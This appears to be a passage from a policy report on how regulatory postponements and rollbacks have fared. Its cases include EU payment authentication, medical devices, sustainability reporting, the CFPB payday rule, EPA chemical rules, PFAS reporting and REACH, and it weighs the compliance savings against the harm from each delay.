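Strong customer authentication requires a bank to check a payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. EU law required it for online card payments from September 14, 2019. Many banks and shops were not ready, and strict enforcement would have blocked a large number of genuine payments.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, had suggested earlier in 2019 that firms could have more time. Fieldfisher's *New deadline for strong customer authentication* reports that, in response, some national regulators announced a migration period and others offered no flexibility. In October the EBA (2019) set a common deadline of December 31, 2020 and listed what payment firms had to do before then.

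The law's start date did not move. FinTech Futures' *EBA sets December 2020 migration deadline for SCA compliance* reports that regulators had to tell firms they had a reprieve from sanctions, not a delay of the rule. Under EU payments law, a customer does not normally bear the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank failed to require strong authentication. The industry therefore still had a financial reason to install the checks while regulators held off on sanctions.

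Most of the system was working when the EBA collected figures after the deadline, according to the summary in Financial Institutions News' *EBA reports on industry readiness for SCA* (2021).

| Measure | Share ready |
|---|---|
| Merchants able to support the checks | 99% |
| Payment cards enabled for them | 94% |
| Payment users enrolled | 82% |
| Card payments that complied, as merchants' banks reported | 92% |
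| Card payments that complied, as cardholders' banks reported | 87% |

These figures are approximate. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* warns that some firms interpreted the reporting instructions differently. Countries with many cross-border payments could also look less ready than they were. Even so, they show that nearly every merchant could support the checks within months of the deadline, while almost a fifth of customers were not yet enrolled.

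Fraud fell as firms introduced the checks. The EBA (2021) found a significant drop in the number and value of fraudulent online card payments over the nine months in which readiness improved. According to European Central Bank figures reported in The Paypers' *European Central Bank reveals sharp decline in card fraud*, fraud on online and telephone card payments was 12% lower in 2021 than in 2020, and fraud at shop tills and cash machines was 6% lower. The authentication rule did not cause the 6% fall, which the central bank credits to the spread of industry standards against counterfeit cards.

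Subtracting one from the other gives a crude estimate that the rule cut remote fraud by about 6%, but the two types of fraud might not have followed the same trend without the rule, because the pandemic changed how people shopped and where criminals operated. A separate EBA paper compared payments within the same period and found that fraud was significantly less common among strongly authenticated payments in almost all instances. But the payments without the checks were not a random group, since the law exempts some low-risk ones and others involved banks outside the EU. Together, the evidence supports the view that the checks reduced fraud, and so that postponing them allowed some additional fraud.

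The UK regulator favoured an 18-month extension, three months more than the EBA allowed, according to *European supervisor sets new deadline for strong customer authentication*. It later moved the deadline again, eventually to March 2022, 30 months after the original date. In 2021 the EU was therefore enforcing the rule while the UK was not. The UK is still a poor comparison group, because British cardholders bought from EU shops that had already installed the checks, and European criminals could turn to British targets. A larger fall in EU fraud would not by itself measure the harm from Britain's longer delay.

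The checks have also become less useful against payment fraud as a whole. The EBA (2025), in a joint study with the European Central Bank, reports that fraud losses in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate of fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments. Strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but criminals increasingly trick customers into making the payment themselves. By the time a delayed rule starts, the threat may therefore have changed, and the rule may protect the public less than it would have during the delay.

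### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 replaced older directives with stricter requirements. An independent certifying body (a "notified body" in EU law) must assess riskier devices, such as implants, before makers can sell them. The regulation also required a new assessment for devices already certified under the old directives.

rapath's *Transitional provisions & timelines* lists the dates. The regulation was due to apply from May 26, 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. It has applied to new devices since May 26, 2021. Older devices could remain on sale under their existing certificates, until May 2024 at the latest.

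By early 2023 it was clear that many older devices would not get new certificates in time. The EU had designated 36 certifying bodies under the new regulation, and another 26 had applied. According to the recitals to the 2023 amendment, reproduced by EU Monitor, the certifying bodies still lacked the capacity to assess all the devices, and many manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, were not sufficiently prepared.

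The EU then extended the deadline for older devices to December 2027 for higher-risk ones and December 2028 for the rest, about three and a half to four and a half years beyond the previous limit. EUbusiness, which published the Commission's answers to questions about the proposal, reports that the extension did not change the substance of the requirements.

DQS's *Regulation (EU) 2023/607 extension of the transitional period* lists the conditions device makers had to meet to get the extra time. By May 26, 2024, they needed a quality management system that met the new regulation and had to apply formally for an assessment. By September 26, they needed a signed agreement with a certifying body. The device had to keep meeting the old directives, present no unacceptable risk to patients and undergo no significant change in design or intended use.

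These conditions were a considerable improvement on simply changing the date, because a maker that did nothing lost its right to sell the device and so could not just wait for another extension. But the condition on design gave makers a reason to leave older devices unchanged, since any device they wanted to improve significantly had to go through the new assessment first.

The European Commission's *Q&A on practical aspects related to the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (2023) explains that the amendment also removed the "sell-off" deadline, after which suppliers could no longer pass on older devices that manufacturers had already put on the market. Removing it avoids throwing away usable stock, but it is also a form of grandfathering, because devices already in the supply chain can reach hospitals after the transition ends without meeting the new requirements.

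The harm from the delay is hard to estimate because the older devices had been through a less demanding assessment, so the public lost only the difference between the old and new levels of protection. Keeping the 2024 deadline could also have harmed patients, because hospitals would have lost devices that had no certified replacement. Medical devices are therefore the strongest case for postponement among these rules. That does not excuse the original timetable, since the regulation's success always depended on having enough certifying bodies.

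The same shortage held up the companion regulation on diagnostic tests, which has applied since May 2022. In January 2022 the EU extended the deadlines for older tests to between May 2025 and May 2028, depending on risk and type. Mondaq's *Extension to EU MDR transition periods finalised* predicted that the certifying bodies would be unable to cope with tests either. In 2024 the EU extended the deadlines again, to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. In December 2025, before either regulation's transition had ended, the Commission proposed rewriting parts of both.

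### The sustainability stop-the-clock

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive was to apply to companies in waves. The largest listed companies were already reporting when the Commission proposed its first omnibus on February 26, 2025. Other large companies were to publish their first reports in 2026, covering 2025, and listed small and medium-sized companies in 2027.

The omnibus contained one directive to postpone the duties and another to narrow them, as a timeline from WU Vienna shows. The Council adopted the postponement on April 14, 2025. The postponement moved the second wave's first reports to 2028 and the third wave's to 2029, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus Stop-the-Clock Directive published in Official Journal of the EU*. It also gave the largest companies another year to comply with a separate due diligence directive, which requires companies to look for human rights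 and environmental problems in their operations and supply chains.

The European Commission (2025) presented the delay as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive by reducing regulatory burdens. The delay was not caused by a missing database or certifying body. Its practical purpose was to stop companies spending money on reports that the second directive might make unnecessary, so it made sense mainly if lawmakers then cut the duties.

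The final directive, which the Council adopted on February 24, 2026, cut the number of companies covered further than the Commission had proposed. It covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). The Commission had wanted to release about 80% of the companies covered. *When EU simplification becomes deregulation*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, puts the final figure at around 90%. Due diligence is now compulsory only for companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and the directive removes the requirement to adopt a climate transition plan.

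Most of the companies that gained two more years in April 2025 will therefore never have to start reporting. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* notes that the final directive kept the postponed dates for second-wave companies that remain covered, which will first report in 2028. It also lets member states exempt companies that were already reporting but now fall below the threshold, so some companies that met the original timetable may stop reporting after paying the full one-off cost of starting.

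The delay also created a gap that later reports may not fill. A company that first reports in 2028 publishes figures for 2027, so investors will not have mandatory figures from it for 2025 and 2026. This loss is harder to see than the accidents a postponed safety rule would allow, because nobody can easily tell what an investor or employee would have done with the missing reports.

### The payday-lending rule

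A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower must normally repay in one payment on their next payday. Many cannot afford to and take out another loan. In November 2017 the CFPB published a rule addressing two parts of the problem.

- Its underwriting provisions required lenders to judge reasonably whether a borrower could repay the loan and still meet basic living expenses, without borrowing again within 30 days. Lenders could skip this test for some loans that met other conditions.
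- Its payment provisions stopped lenders from trying to withdraw money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts in a row, unless the borrower gave new permission.

Most of the rule was due to apply from August 19, 2019. In January 2018, under new leadership, the bureau announced that it would reconsider the rule. In February 2019 it proposed to revoke the underwriting provisions, and to postpone them until November 2020 while it decided whether to revoke them.

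The bureau had learned of practical obstacles that might have justified a delay. Before making a loan under the simpler route, lenders had to check the borrower's history in a credit information system registered with the bureau, and no such system had registered by June 2019. Without one, the bureau estimated, lenders would have had to apply the full test to every loan, and the number of payday loans would have fallen by 92% to 93%. But the bureau said it was postponing the rule so that it could finish its reconsideration first, not because of these obstacles.

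The main argument for postponement was that complying with the rule might force some small lenders to close, and that they might stay closed even if the bureau then revoked it. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to borrowers. Someone who defaults on a loan during the delay, or loses a car that secured it, does not recover the loss when the rule starts.

The bureau quantified only the lenders' side of that comparison. It estimated that the 15 months would preserve $4.25 billion to $4.5 billion in revenue for payday lenders, and $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion for lenders whose loans are secured on the borrower's car. These figures are revenue, not savings in compliance costs, and the payday figure may be too high. The bureau assumed that the rule would have cut payday revenue by 62% to 68%, but a footnote in the same document gives 37% to 48% as the most likely fall if lenders could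 use the simpler route. Using the lower range would reduce the estimate by about a third.

The bureau estimated that the delay would let about 6% of payday borrowers take out a loan they otherwise could not have. It also accepted that borrowers would be exposed for another 15 months to long, unexpected series of loans, to default and to being unable to pay for essentials, but it gave no total for these losses. Consumer groups argued that the bureau should count the lenders' extra revenue as a cost to consumers, since it came from fees consumers paid. The bureau treated the fees as the price of the loans and declined to count them twice.

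The CFPB's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2020) revoked the underwriting provisions with effect from October 20, 2020, 30 days before their postponed start date, so they never applied. In 2019, one group had warned the bureau that many lenders would not change their practices for a rule that might itself change.

The CFPB left the payment provisions in place in 2019 and 2020, but lenders had challenged the rule in court and a judge had suspended it. The rule took eight years to become effective, and American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule* attributes most of that time to such lawsuits. The payment provisions began to apply on March 30, 2025, two days after the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them. According to The National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM* (2026), the CFPB now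 plans to reconsider the provisions, including their compliance dates.

The bureau's rule on small-business lending data is on a similar path. It would have required lenders to report the price and type of credit and whether women or members of minorities owned the applicant's business. Three courts suspended the rule, and the bureau extended its deadlines in June 2024 and again in October 2025. Cooley's *CFPB Seeks to Narrow Section 1071 Rule* reports that the bureau then proposed to cover fewer lenders and collect less data. The SBA Office of Advocacy supported the second extension as an interim measure but urged the bureau to rescind or change the rule.

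### How the postponed rules fared

| Rule | Reason for the delay | Length | Readiness | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II | Data systems and technical rules unfinished | 1 year | 10% of firms "very ready" when the delay was proposed | Applied in full from January 2018 |
| Strong customer authentication | Banks and shops unprepared | Enforcement only: about 15 months in the EU, 30 in the UK | 87–92% of EU card payments compliant after the deadline | Regulators began to enforce it in full |
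| Medical devices and diagnostic tests | Pandemic, then too few certifying bodies | 1 year for devices, then several more for older products | Many manufacturers unprepared in 2023 | Delayed again; older products still in transition |
| Sustainability reporting | Lawmakers planned to narrow the duties | 2 years | New date not yet reached | Cut; about 90% of companies released |
| Payday loan underwriting | Regulator planned to revoke the duties | 15 months | No registered information system in 2019 | Revoked a month before the new date |
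| Small-business lending data | Court orders | Extended twice | New date not yet reached when the cut was proposed | Delayed again; narrowing proposed |

Two of the six rules took effect intact. Authorities delayed two others again, and one of these, the small-business lending rule, may also be narrowed. They cut the remaining two before the postponed start date. Including small companies' exemption from section 404(b) and the US chemical accident rule, which regulators also delayed and then narrowed, would bring the total to four cuts out of eight.

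These proportions do not give the odds for the next postponement, because the cases are not a random sample. Rules that a government delays and then abandons attract lawsuits and press coverage, so they are better remembered than rules that start a year late and work as planned. The list also mixes very different laws. The three American rules came from the CFPB and the SEC, which could change direction after an election, whereas most EU delays needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

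The cases differ more clearly in what happened during the delay. For MiFID II, the Commission completed the technical rules that firms had been waiting for. For strong customer authentication, the EBA gave firms a list of tasks, required regulators to oversee the work and collected data on progress. In both cases the extra time was used to address a known obstacle, and officials could check whether firms were overcoming it.

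The sustainability and payday delays served only to give lawmakers or regulators time to reconsider the duties, so firms had little reason to prepare. An observer could have seen this at once, because in both cases the authorities proposed postponing the rule and cutting it at the same time.

The medical device extension falls in between. Its conditions gave manufacturers definite tasks and dates, but it could not by itself create more certifying bodies. A shortage of those bodies can outlast the new deadline even if every manufacturer complies.

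None of this proves that postponement causes repeal. The CFPB had already decided it had strong reasons to revoke the underwriting provisions, and it might have revoked them just as quickly if they had applied on time. But delay does make a rule easier to cut later. Firms that have not yet paid the one-off cost of complying have more to gain from opposing the rule than firms that have. The people the rule would have protected have less to defend, because they have never had the protection and may not know they were due to receive it.

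## Delaying and narrowing chemical safety rules

Chemical safety rules protect life and health, while most of the postponed rules in the previous section protected people's money or information. The evidence on what happens without chemical safety rules includes both deaths that researchers can count and harm they have to model. A coroner can record the cause when a worker dies using paint stripper, but when a chemical slightly raises the risk of cancer for millions of people, nobody can tell which patients would have stayed healthy without it.

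Analysts usually estimate the harm from delaying a rule by multiplying the number of people exposed by the extra risk of disease and the cost of each case. As an invented example, if 10 million people use a product that causes one extra cancer a year per 100,000 users, and each case costs society €500,000, the harm is 100 cases, or €50 million, a year. The risk is uncertain because researchers often have to estimate it from animals given high doses. If the true risk is one in a million, the harm is only €5 million a year. Counts of actual deaths are more certain, but a death during a delay results from the delay only if the rule would have prevented it.

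### The American and European systems

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US law on industrial chemicals, let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without safety tests, one of the largest cases of grandfathering. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, and danger was hard to show without tests. Over three decades, the agency ordered tests for about 200 chemicals. EPA also had to choose the least burdensome way of controlling a risk, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of its asbestos ban, partly on that ground. Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now review existing chemicals by set deadlines, can order tests more easily, and must act on any chemical that it finds to pose an unreasonable risk. According to Toxic-Free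 Future, a campaign group, more than 250 organisations wrote to Senate leaders in July 2026 to oppose what they called industry-led efforts to weaken the law.

Under the EU's regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH), a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data, or it may not sell the substance. Larger quantities require more data. According to the Council of the EU's *Chemicals*, ECHA and the member states can then restrict or ban a substance if companies cannot manage its risks. REACH took effect in 2007 and gave companies until 2018 at the latest to register chemicals already on the market.

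Many of the registered data proved incomplete. Companies can start selling a substance once ECHA gives it a registration number, which happens before anyone has examined the quality of the studies. Of the 286 registrations that ECHA examined in 2018, 211 (74%) lacked important safety information. This overstates the share among all registrations, because ECHA mostly picks files in which it suspects gaps. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened files for chemicals sold in the largest quantities, judged about a third of them non-compliant and found many others too complex to settle quickly. The EU later raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. A company that leaves out a required study has not met the legal condition for selling the chemical, although the gap does not mean that the chemical is dangerous.

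### The chemical accident rule

The Clean Air Act requires about 12,500 American refineries, chemical plants, water works and other sites with large stocks of dangerous substances to plan against accidental releases. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. EPA strengthened these requirements in the Chemical Disaster Rule, which it published on January 13, 2017, a week before Donald Trump first became president. After an accident, a site would have to find the root cause and hire an outside auditor. Some industries would have to consider safer technology. Sites would have to coordinate with local emergency services and tell the public more about their hazards.

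EPA based the rule on its own accident records. Over ten years, the sites had reported more than 1,500 accidents. These killed nearly 60 people and led about 17,000 to seek medical treatment or report injuries. Almost 500,000 people had to evacuate or shelter indoors, and property damage exceeded $2 billion. EPA valued the measurable harm at about $275 million a year and the cost of the new duties at about $132 million. It did not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent. On those figures, the rule's benefits would match its cost if it prevented nearly half of that harm. The true break-even point is lower, because EPA could not put a value on some losses, such as environmental damage.

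EPA's new leadership first suspended the rule for three months, then in June 2017 postponed its effective date by 20 months, to February 2019. Industry groups and several states had asked EPA to reconsider the rule. They argued that its public disclosures could help terrorists choose targets. They also said they had no proper chance to respond when federal investigators announced, two days before the comment period closed, that the Texas fire was deliberate. EPA said it needed the time to weigh these objections and hear from the public.

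Community groups, a union and several states sued EPA. In August 2018, the D.C. Circuit appeals court struck down the postponement in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend a rule for up to three months while it reconsiders it. EPA thought three months was too short, so it relied on its general power to write rules. E&E News' *Court torpedoes Trump EPA bid to delay safety standards* quotes the judges' reply that "this is not EPA's call", because Congress had set the limit.

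The court also found the delay arbitrary because EPA had not adequately explained why it had changed its position, according to Justia's summary of *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018). The judges noted that EPA itself had found "a need for improvements to protect worker and community safety". The State of New Jersey (2018) and other states quoted this passage when they urged EPA not to repeal the rule.

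The judgment limits one type of delay. The court objected to EPA holding the rule back while it decided what to do, without amending the rule's substance. The payday-lending and EU sustainability postponements were delays of the same type, but the Clean Air Act's three-month limit applied to neither. The legislature itself made the EU postponement, and it could change the deadlines because it had written them.

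The rule took effect in September 2018 but changed little at the plants, because most of its duties were not due to start until March 2021. In late 2019 EPA removed the main ones, including outside audits, root-cause investigations and safer-technology reviews. It estimated that this would save companies about $88 million a year, two-thirds of what the whole rule would have cost. EPA argued that accidents were already becoming less common and that states with similar requirements had shown no clear improvement from them. The state comparison is the right kind of evidence, but serious accidents are so rare that only a very large effect would be visible in one state's record.

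EPA changed course again under President Biden. According to the agency's history of the programme, the administrator signed a replacement rule in February 2024, aimed especially at industries with high accident rates. Sites had until May 2027 to meet most of the duties and until May 2028 to revise the plans they file with EPA. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports that states and industry groups challenged the rule in court, and that in December 2024 EPA rejected an industry petition to reconsider it.

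The second Trump administration's EPA proposed cutting back the 2024 rule, including its provisions on safer technology, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane counts 14 substantive issues in the proposal and says it would rescind several of the most significant changes made in 2024 (*EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations*, 2026). In August 2026 the firm expected a final rule before the end of the year. EPA has adopted the requirement to review safer technology twice, but no site has yet had to comply with it.

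The harm done by the original delay is hard to estimate. Earthjustice's *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule* counts more than 58 major incidents while the rule was on hold, including an April 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Wisconsin that forced thousands of people to evacuate. Earthjustice represented the groups that sued, but the incidents are real. The count does not show how many of them the rule would have prevented. Even without the delay, most of the duties would not have applied for another three years. The main exception, a duty to coordinate with local emergency services that was due in March 2018, might have reduced the damage from some accidents but would seldom have prevented one.

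The repeal probably did more harm than the delay, because without the repeal the remaining duties would have applied from 2021. The repeal's harm cannot be calculated from EPA's figures, which include the cost of accidents but not the share of that cost the duties would have prevented.

### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent that removes paint quickly. Its vapour is heavier than air and collects in small rooms such as bathrooms, where it can stop a person breathing or trigger a heart attack. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, experts had linked it to deaths as early as the 1940s, and a Californian agency found in 2013 that hardware store clerks seemed unaware of the danger. The EU withdrew paint strippers containing it from general use in 2011.

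EPA documented the risk in 2014 and in January 2017 proposed banning sales to consumers and most other users. Manufacturers objected that the ban would lead to job losses. It was one of three bans EPA proposed that winter under the reformed Toxic Substances Control Act, and EcoWatch describes them as the first proposed under the act in more than 25 years. EPA was due to finalise them within months, but late in 2017 the new administration moved all three to its list of "long-term" actions, which has no deadline.

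Hopkins, a reporter at the Center for Public Integrity, found that at least four people had died while using the paint strippers since EPA proposed the ban. Bereaved families met officials and lobbied members of Congress, and large retailers, including Lowe's, Home Depot and Walmart, said they would stop selling the products. In March 2019 EPA banned sales to consumers, effective that November, almost three years after the proposal. The ban did not cover commercial users, and EPA said it would consider a training programme for them instead.

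The narrower ban left out workers, who account for most known deaths from methylene chloride. A 2021 study by Hoang and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* identified 85 deaths from the chemical in the United States between 1980 and 2018, 74 of them at work. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Long-Delayed Methylene Chloride Ban Finalized but Still Leaves Workers at Risk* quotes Wendy Hartley, whose son Kevin died at 21 while refinishing a bathtub at work, as saying, "Kevin wouldn't have been protected by this ban."

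These deaths are the closest the record of deregulation comes to a direct count of harm, but the totals depend on how thoroughly researchers searched for them.

| Source | Deaths found | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety regulator (OSHA) | 17, workers only | 2000–2015 |
| Center for Public Integrity | At least 56 | 1980–2015 |
| Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a campaign group | At least 64 | 1980–2019 |
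| Hoang and colleagues | 85, including 74 at work | 1980–2018 |

The Century Foundation gives the regulator's figure, and Good Morning America gives the campaign group's. Longer searches found more cases, so even the highest total is probably too low. A case can be missed if the doctor doesn't ask what chemicals a middle-aged man was working with before he died of a heart attack.

The count of deaths attributed to the delay itself is too high, because a prompt rule would have prevented at most some of the deaths that followed the proposal. Kevin Hartley, for example, died in April 2017, three months after the proposal. No final rule could have applied by then, since EPA first had to consider public comments and give sellers time to comply.

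Leaving workers out of the ban probably caused more deaths than delaying it did. In 2024 EPA extended the ban to nearly all commercial paint stripping, which was due to end by April 2026. Almost two workers a year died between 1980 and 2018. At that rate, about 12 more would have died between late 2019 and the date the wider ban applied. This figure is an extrapolation, not a count, and it is an upper estimate because some of the earlier deaths involved other uses and small contractors could no longer buy the product at the large hardware chains.

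Another of the three proposals covered trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent that causes cancer. EPA finalised a ban in December 2024, eight years after first proposing one. Nobody can compile a list of this delay's victims like the one by Hoang and colleagues, because a worker who breathed the solvent during those years may develop kidney cancer in the 2030s or later, and it will look like any other kidney cancer. Delays that cause chronic disease therefore attract less attention than delays that cause sudden deaths, even if they do more harm.

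### PFAS reporting

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They break down extremely slowly, and research has linked some of them to cancer and weaker immune responses. In 2019, Congress ordered EPA to find out who had been making and importing them. EPA's rule of October 2023 requires every company that made or imported PFAS in any year from 2011 to 2022 to report how it used and disposed of them, how much it exposed workers to them, and what it knows about their effects on health and the environment.

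No company has yet had to report. EPA has moved the opening of the reporting period three times.

| Decision | Reporting opens | EPA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | November 12, 2024 | Original date |
| September 2024 | July 11, 2025 | Lack of resources |
| May 2025 | April 13, 2026 | More time to build and test the reporting software |
| April 2026 | January 31, 2027, or 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, if earlier | Revision of the rule unfinished |

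EPA first delayed its PFAS reporting rule to finish preparing for it, and later to reconsider it. The Biden administration announced the first postponement, which EPA attributed to a shortage of resources, a practical problem like the missing data systems that delayed MiFID II. The second postponement gave the agency nine more months. In November 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *EPA extends PFAS reporting start date under TSCA Section 8(a)(7)*, EPA proposed to narrow the rule, and the third postponement puts off reporting until after that change.

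The proposed exemptions cover much of what companies would have reported. Clifford Chance's *EPA further delays TSCA PFAS reporting rule* (2026) lists imported articles, low concentrations, by-products, impurities, research chemicals and some intermediates that never leave the production process. EPA had not finalised the exemptions by May 2026. Because Congress ordered the rule, the agency cannot simply drop it, so the exemptions will determine how much information it collects.

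There is a reasonable case for some of the exemptions. A shop that imported jackets in 2012 may have no idea what the supplier used to waterproof them, and it would spend money asking and learn little. EPA estimated industry's one-off cost at roughly $800 million when it adopted the PFAS reporting rule. But imported goods are one of the main ways PFAS enter the country, and if importers need not report, EPA will know much less about where the chemicals are. The period companies must report on ended in 2022, so each postponement also makes the records older and harder to find.

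Nobody can count or model the harm from this delay with any confidence, though the Standard Cost Model can still estimate how much companies save. Regulators would have learned from the PFAS reports which uses and sites to investigate first, and any health benefit would have depended on what they then did.

### The REACH revision

In its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability of October 2020, the European Commission promised to revise REACH. The strategy aimed to keep the most harmful substances, such as those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones, out of consumer products unless they are essential. A note from the Council of the EU lists other gaps the revision was meant to close, including incomplete registration files, slow authorisation and restriction of substances, and non-compliant imports.

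The Commission first planned to present the revision in 2022 but postponed it repeatedly. In September 2025 it submitted a draft to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, and the board gave a negative opinion. The following month EU leaders called for a revision to make the chemical industry more competitive. Weizman (2026) reports in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* that by March 2026 the Commission was preparing to abandon the normal legislative route and that its aims had shifted from environmental protection to industrial competitiveness.

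On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she considered it inappropriate to reopen the regulation when companies needed legal certainty. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision, telling C&I (*EU REACH regulation*) that REACH was already one of the strictest chemical laws in the world and that companies needed less bureaucracy.

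In July 2023 the Guardian reported on a leaked draft of the Commission's impact assessment, which estimated that the planned restrictions would save €11 billion to €31 billion a year in health costs, about ten times what they would cost industry. These savings are modelled, and they depend on how many people the chemicals reach, how much disease they cause and what value the Commission puts on each case.

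Multiplying that estimate by the years of delay would exaggerate the loss. The Commission never proposed the restrictions, Parliament and the Council might have weakened them, and companies would have had years to comply. A revision presented in 2022 might not have affected products until near the end of the decade. But if the model is even roughly right, each year without the restrictions would eventually cost far more than the total annual savings the Commission claims from the chemicals omnibus.

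All existing duties under REACH still apply after the revision was abandoned, and the Commission can still restrict substances under the current text. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* adds that the Commission can still make minor changes through a committee procedure that needs no vote in Parliament. The Commission could use this procedure to fix technical faults, but Parliament would have much less say over any change made this way that lowered protection.

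### The chemicals omnibus

While the revision stalled, the Commission proposed its sixth omnibus on July 8, 2025, which would change the rules on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. Euronews (2025) reports that the responsible vice-president, Stéphane Séjourné, called the chemical industry a cornerstone of the European economy that was "increasingly under threat". The Commission claimed that the changes would save companies at least €363 million a year, an average of about €12,500 for each of the EU's 29,000 chemical companies. Like the other early omnibuses, the proposal had no impact assessment, so the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had none to review.

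The part on labels mostly concerned format. In 2024 the EU had tightened its rules on hazard labels, setting font sizes and spacing so that people could read them. Companies complained that they would have to redesign huge numbers of labels, and the Commission proposed more general requirements and greater use of digital labels. This fits the definition of simplification if buyers can still find and read the warnings.

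The cosmetics proposals went further. HEAL (2025), a European network of health groups, describes the existing rule as a general ban on substances in cosmetics that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. Companies could use these substances, known as CMRs, only under narrow exceptions. The Commission proposed to widen the exceptions and give companies longer to sell products containing a newly banned substance.

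One of the proposed exceptions covered substances known to be harmful only if people swallow or inhale them. A dust that is dangerous to breathe may be harmless when bound in a face cream, but people swallow lipstick and breathe in sprays, so the danger depends on the product as well as the chemical.

*Sixth Omnibus on chemicals* (ClientEarth, 2025) reports that ten health and environmental organisations, including ClientEarth, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. The Commission replied that the amendments were targeted and technical, and that it had identified "no detrimental impacts to human health and the environment". ClientEarth answered that allowing carcinogens in more products, or for longer, would increase people's exposure to them. It also objected that the Commission had held no public consultation. The Commission said its workshops served a similar purpose, but only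 a handful of the 577 participants in the workshop on labels came from non-governmental organisations.

ClientEarth's argument about exposure is sound, but the €100 billion a year it cites as the cost of cancer in Europe is not an estimate of the harm the omnibus would cause. The figure covers all cancers, and cosmetics probably account for a very small part of it. ClientEarth also argues that weaker rules would not help European producers compete with imports, since the same rules apply to both. That is a good objection to the claim that the omnibus would counter unfair foreign competition, though lower compliance costs could still leave European companies with more money to invest.

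The cosmetics industry welcomed the package when it appeared, but governments and Parliament were more cautious. National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) reports that the Council firmly rejected making carcinogens easier to use in cosmetics, and that Parliament's environment committee sided with the Council in April 2026. Negotiators agreed on a text that June. The European Parliament's *Chemicals* sets out how the agreed text differs from the Commission's proposal.

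| Subject | Earlier rule | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics with a newly banned CMR, if the company seeks no exemption | Off the market when the ban takes effect | 12 months to stop supplying them, 24 to clear the shops | 6 months and 12 months |
| CMRs harmful only if swallowed or inhaled | Banned unless exempted | Outside the ban | Ban stays |
| Cosmetics with nanomaterials | Notify the Commission six months before sale | No notification | Notify before sale |
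| New label after a stricter hazard classification | Six months, under the 2024 revision | "Without undue delay" | 15 months |
| Chemicals in fertilisers | Extended REACH registration | Standard registration | Extra registration kept for the most harmful |

By this report's definitions, parts of the final law are deregulation, though milder than the Commission wanted. Shops can sell a cosmetic with a banned carcinogen for up to a year longer than before. If a company seeks an exemption, the time limit starts only once the Commission has decided. A company refused because a suitable alternative exists can keep the product in shops for another three years, while one refused because the product is unsafe has nine months.

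Nobody has estimated how many people this will harm, and nobody is likely to, because the extra exposure is brief, the doses are small and any cancers would appear decades later. The Commission's estimate of €363 million a year is for its original proposal, which the final law trimmed.

Parliament approved the law on October 22, 2026, by 477 votes to 59 with 41 abstentions, as Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reports. The Council followed on November 19. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) notes that the law also moves the start of the 2024 labelling rules from January 2028 to January 2030. The EU adopted those rules in October 2024 and originally meant to apply them from mid-2026, but in November 2025 it postponed most of them to 2028. The omnibus also loosened the rules.

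## Removing and narrowing data protection duties

Harm from weak data protection is even harder to count than harm from chemicals. People usually never learn that a company has sold their browsing history, and if an insurer later charges them more, they cannot trace the increase to the sale. Researchers therefore know much more about what data rules cost firms than about what the public loses when governments loosen them. The changes so far range from ending forms that few people read to cancelling privacy rules before they took effect.

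### The end of notification

Under the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, an organisation normally had to notify its national data protection authority before processing personal data by computer. The authority listed the notice in a public register. Exemptions varied by country, and Germany largely exempted firms that appointed their own data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and abolished general notification. According to its preamble, the duty "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data".

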